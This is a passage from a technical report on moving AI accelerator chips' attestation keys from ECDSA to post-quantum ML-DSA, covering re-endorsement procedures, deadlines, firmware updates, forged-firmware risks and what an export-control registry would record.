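Chips could use such a list without a new certificate format. DMTF (2024) planned to start SPDM's post-quantum migration with cases where the other side already has the device's public key. The public list should contain only hashes of the public keys, because Shor's algorithm needs the public key itself. An attacker then can't start computing the private key of a chip that has never attested, unless they can read the public key from the chip, as its owner can.

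### Re-endorsement in seven steps

The maker can protect the chip's own reports by adding ML-DSA to the firmware. Signing with ML-DSA-87 takes about 79 kilobytes of working memory, according to *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Reddy et al., 2026). Code that generates the scheme's public table in pieces needs only about 12 kilobytes, but may have to repeat some calculations. An accelerator has ample memory for this, but the small security processor that handles its keys may not.

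The ROM has locked away the device seed by the time firmware starts, so the firmware has to derive its ML-DSA key from the secret it receives at boot. The maker then has to certify the new key, a process called re-endorsement. One procedure that would fit existing standards is:

1. The owner installs firmware that includes ML-DSA, which the maker has signed with ECDSA as usual. After a restart, the firmware derives an ML-DSA key pair.
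2. The maker sends the chip a nonce. The firmware puts the new public key in a certificate request and signs the request with the new private key.
3. The chip signs the whole request and the nonce with its existing ECDSA key.
4. The maker checks both signatures, the nonce and the ECDSA certificate chain, and looks up the device key in its factory records. It also checks the firmware's measurement, to confirm that code it released made the new key.
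5. A CA that signs with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA certifies the new key under the chip's existing device identifier.
6. The maker stores the request, signatures and certificate, and publishes a dated hash of the record.
7. Customers set their verifiers to require ML-DSA from that chip.

The ECDSA signature in step 3 ties the new key to a known chip. OCP points out in a draft on device identity that a standard SPDM certificate request lacks this link, because only the new key signs it. The draft adds an outer signature made with a key the CA already trusts.

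*Related Certificates for Use in Multiple Authentications within a Protocol* (Becker, Guthrie and Jenkins, 2025), a more general internet standard by NSA staff, covers the same handover but links the new key to the old one less securely. The old key signs only the time and the old certificate's issuer and serial number. Someone who intercepted that signature could apparently attach it to a request for their own key while the CA still considered it recent. The outer signature in OCP's draft prevents this by also covering the new key.

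Becker and colleagues also have the CA put a hash of the old certificate in the new one, so verifiers can see that the two belong together. They allow the hash only in the last certificate of a chain, so if the ML-DSA key certifies later boot layers, the maker has to record the link somewhere else.

The maker also has to trust the chip's firmware to distinguish the chip's own keys from outside keys. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) describes a bug in the TPM reference code that let an attacker get a TPM to certify an outside key as its own. A similar bug during re-endorsement would give an impostor a genuine post-quantum certificate. The maker should record which firmware version made each request, so that it can withdraw the affected certificates if it later finds a flaw in that version.

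Issuing the certificates is the easy part, since a CA signing one a second could cover 100,000 chips in 28 hours. Intel already replaces certificates across whole fleets. After one microcode fix, it told data-centre operators to fetch new certificates for their processors, and customers to refresh any stored copies. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* describes software that automatically arranges new keys for its management engine, a security processor in many PCs, after certain firmware updates. Intel designed these processes in advance, but the maker of an ECDSA-only accelerator may have to build a re-endorsement service while its customers wait.

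### The deadline for the old key's signature

Suppose a chip gets its ML-DSA certificate in 2029 and forging ECDSA becomes possible in 2034. A verifier can still rely on the certificate in 2036, because nobody could have forged the chip's request in 2029. If the chip first applies in 2035, the maker can't tell whether a valid ECDSA signature came from the chip or from someone who had computed the chip's private key. An attacker could compute the key in advance, so a strict time limit on the reply wouldn't help.

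In *An Attribute for Statement of Possession of a Private Key*, Housley (2025) advises that a key used to authenticate another key should be at least as strong as that key. The standard covers encryption keys and forbids using its method to get a signing certificate, but the same reasoning applies here. ECDSA is strong enough to authenticate an ML-DSA key only while nobody can forge ECDSA signatures.

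The maker may not know when that time has ended, so a cautious one would stop ordinary re-endorsement years before the expected date, perhaps at the end of 2030, when several of the US deadlines fall.

Some chips will miss any such date, because owners keep spares in storage, dealers hold used cards, and some data centres have no internet connection. Disconnected data centres are fairly easy to deal with, because staff can carry the requests out and the certificates back, as long as the maker accepts a nonce that is several days old. Stored chips need someone to install and power them before the cut-off. Richardson describes a similar problem for devices that check internet names with a built-in key. If such a device goes years without power, its key may be too old to verify the address of the update that would replace it.

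A maker could still re-endorse a late chip under supervision. The Trusted Computing Group's guidance describes a close parallel for TPMs whose RSA keys may be unsafe. The old RSA key is used once to establish trust in a new elliptic-curve key, a step the group calls a leap of faith. IT staff can reduce the risk by doing this in a trusted place while they install new firmware. The group compares this to the coming move to ML-KEM. For an accelerator, a technician at a repair centre could connect directly to the chip and read out its new key. Customers would then rely on the technician to confirm by inspection that the chip was genuine.

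### When the next update changes the key

Under DICE, a firmware update changes the firmware's secret, which also changes the ML-DSA key. OCP's draft calls the result certificate deactivation. The certificate stays formally valid, but the chip no longer has the matching private key. Reinstalling the old firmware brings the key back, so the maker has to revoke the certificates of flawed firmware versions separately.

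Updates become a serious problem after the cut-off. Suppose version 1 has a certified ML-DSA key and the owner installs version 2 in 2035. Version 1 can't calculate version 2's key in advance, because it has no access to the seed. After the restart, only the ROM's ECDSA signature can show that the new key belongs to the chip, and an attacker might be able to forge that signature by then. The owner would have to choose between a security fix and a trustworthy identity, or send the chip for supervised re-endorsement.

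Newer TPMs can use a CA in the bootloader to certify a replacement key automatically after an update. This would not protect a chip whose bootloader signs with ECDSA, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signature on the new key's certificate.

The maker could reduce the problem by putting ML-DSA and little else in a small first layer of firmware, which would certify the keys of the layers above it. The first layer's secret depends only on its own code and settings, so the maker could update the larger layers without changing the certified key. Fixing a flaw in the first layer would still require re-endorsement, so the maker would have to test that layer almost as carefully as ROM.

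### Shared secrets, added modules and retirement

A chip and a verifier that share a secret do not need signatures. The verifier sends a nonce, the chip returns an HMAC of the nonce and the chip's measurements, and the verifier recomputes the HMAC to check it. A quantum computer gives an attacker little help against a 256-bit secret. SPDM has supported key exchange based on a shared secret since version 1.1.

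Some makers already have suitable secrets. Intel stores root keys for some server platforms and uses them to calculate the public keys that it certifies. If an operator registers a platform by a different route, Intel discards the platform's root keys after deriving the certified key, and a flag in the certificate shows whether Intel kept them. A maker with such a database could calculate a chip's ML-DSA public key and certify it without relying on an ECDSA signature, provided the chip has code to derive the same key from the same secret. Unlike ordinary re-endorsement, this would still work after ECDSA had been broken.

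If the maker kept no secret, it has to agree on one with each chip. It could use ML-KEM for this, but the chip would have to authenticate the exchange with ECDSA, so the same deadline applies. The firmware also has to keep the secret through later updates.

Anyone who has the secret can impersonate the chip, so the maker can't give it to customers. Customers would instead have to ask the maker's server to check every attestation, and they would need a post-quantum signature on the server's answer. The secrets for a million chips would fit in a 32-megabyte file, so a single theft could expose them all.

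An owner could instead add a security module with its own ML-DSA key to the board or server. The module can prove its own identity, but it relies on messages on the board to identify the accelerator. If the accelerator signs those messages with ECDSA, an operator who has broken the accelerator's key can connect an impostor, and the module will report it as genuine. A module is therefore more useful to an owner who wants to detect remote attackers than to a renter who distrusts the operator.

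D'Onghia and Lioy propose a software version for servers with older TPMs. The TPM signs its report with ECDSA, and an extension to the operating system's TPM driver adds a post-quantum signature. The proposal, which is only at the design stage, would avoid replacing hardware, but an operator who controls the operating system could probably use the post-quantum key to sign a false report.

The owner can move retired chips to work that doesn't depend on attestation, such as training its own models in its own building, instead of scrapping them. Their ROM would still accept forged firmware, though, and a buyer would probably pay less for a chip whose authenticity it can't verify.

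### Forged firmware after the identity changes

Giving a chip a post-quantum identity doesn't change which firmware its ROM accepts, so someone who can forge the maker's ECDSA signature can still run their own code on the chip.

A verifier can still detect forged firmware on a re-endorsed chip. If the first layer's code is different, the ROM gives it a different secret and it can't derive the certified ML-DSA key, so a verifier that requires that key will reject the chip. The genuine first layer should also check later layers with ML-DSA, because otherwise an attacker could leave the first layer unchanged and forge the later ones.

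This protection disappears if the designer derives the ML-DSA key from a secret that doesn't depend on the code, so that the key survives every update. Forged firmware would receive the same secret and could sign convincing reports. A key that changes with the firmware is harder to certify but much safer on a chip with an ECDSA-only ROM.

Attestation detects forged firmware but doesn't stop it. Forged firmware could still disable the accelerator or steal data from an owner who never attests the chip. Owners can reduce this risk by limiting who can deliver firmware to the chip. For example, the server could accept updates only from one management system, which would check an ML-DSA signature before passing the image on. Richardson warns that a server's management controller usually has complete access to the main processor's memory, devices and disks. The controller therefore needs its own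 post-quantum boot check before it can protect anything else.

A separate chip that checks the firmware gives stronger protection. It would sit between the accelerator and the flash memory that holds the firmware, keep the accelerator off until it had verified a post-quantum signature, and block later writes to the memory. The maker could attach this signature alongside the ECDSA signature that the ROM expects. Reddy et al. describe such parallel signatures as simple to add to existing boot systems.

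The checking chip has to make sure that the accelerator loads exactly the data it verified, because an attacker might swap the memory's contents after the check. It can't check firmware that a driver on the server sends directly to the accelerator. Adding a checking chip to a board already in service may be impractical, and an operator with physical access could bypass it. Isolation and external checks therefore protect owners from outsiders, but give little assurance to renters or export-control officials.

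### What a registry should record at manufacture

A registry of accelerators, like the one CSET proposes for export control, would have to identify each chip as the same device before and after a change of algorithm. The table gives a suggested minimum record.

| What to record | Why a migration needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Serial number, model and permanent device identifier | Links old and new keys to one chip |
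| Algorithm and hash of every public key, including ML-DSA keys not yet in use | Identifies genuine keys without relying on an ECDSA certificate |
| Issuer, notBefore and notAfter for each certificate in the chain | Shows which chips will lose a valid chain, and when |
| Inputs from which the chip derives each key | Shows whether an update or a new owner will change the key |
| Signature schemes that the ROM accepts, and any blank slots for key hashes | Shows which chips will stay open to forged firmware |
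| Whether firmware can add a signature scheme, and the memory available | Shows which chips the maker can re-endorse |
| Whether the maker keeps a secret for the chip | Shows whether re-endorsement is possible after ECDSA fails |

Most of this fits in a few hundred bytes per chip. OCP has already defined codes for four of the inputs to a key: the owner's fuses, the first changeable code, later code, and a key the owner supplies. Each chip's record needs room for several keys, because IEEE's *P802.1AReg Support for ML-DSA*, an amendment to the device-identity standard, adds all three versions of ML-DSA. The registry should regularly publish a dated hash of its contents, so nobody can later add a chip with a false date.

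At each re-endorsement, the registry should record the new key, the old key used to endorse it, the firmware version, the date and the name of anyone who supervised. Housley recommends that when a CA revokes a compromised signing certificate, it also revoke the certificates obtained using that certificate's key. A registry can apply the same rule only if it has recorded which old key was used to endorse each new one.

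In export control, a chip's owner may be trying to deceive the registry, so officials would need to set a deadline for re-endorsement while ECDSA is still safe and tell owners well in advance. If 9,600 of 10,000 registered chips were re-endorsed in time, inspectors would have 400 to look for, though many would probably be broken or in storage.
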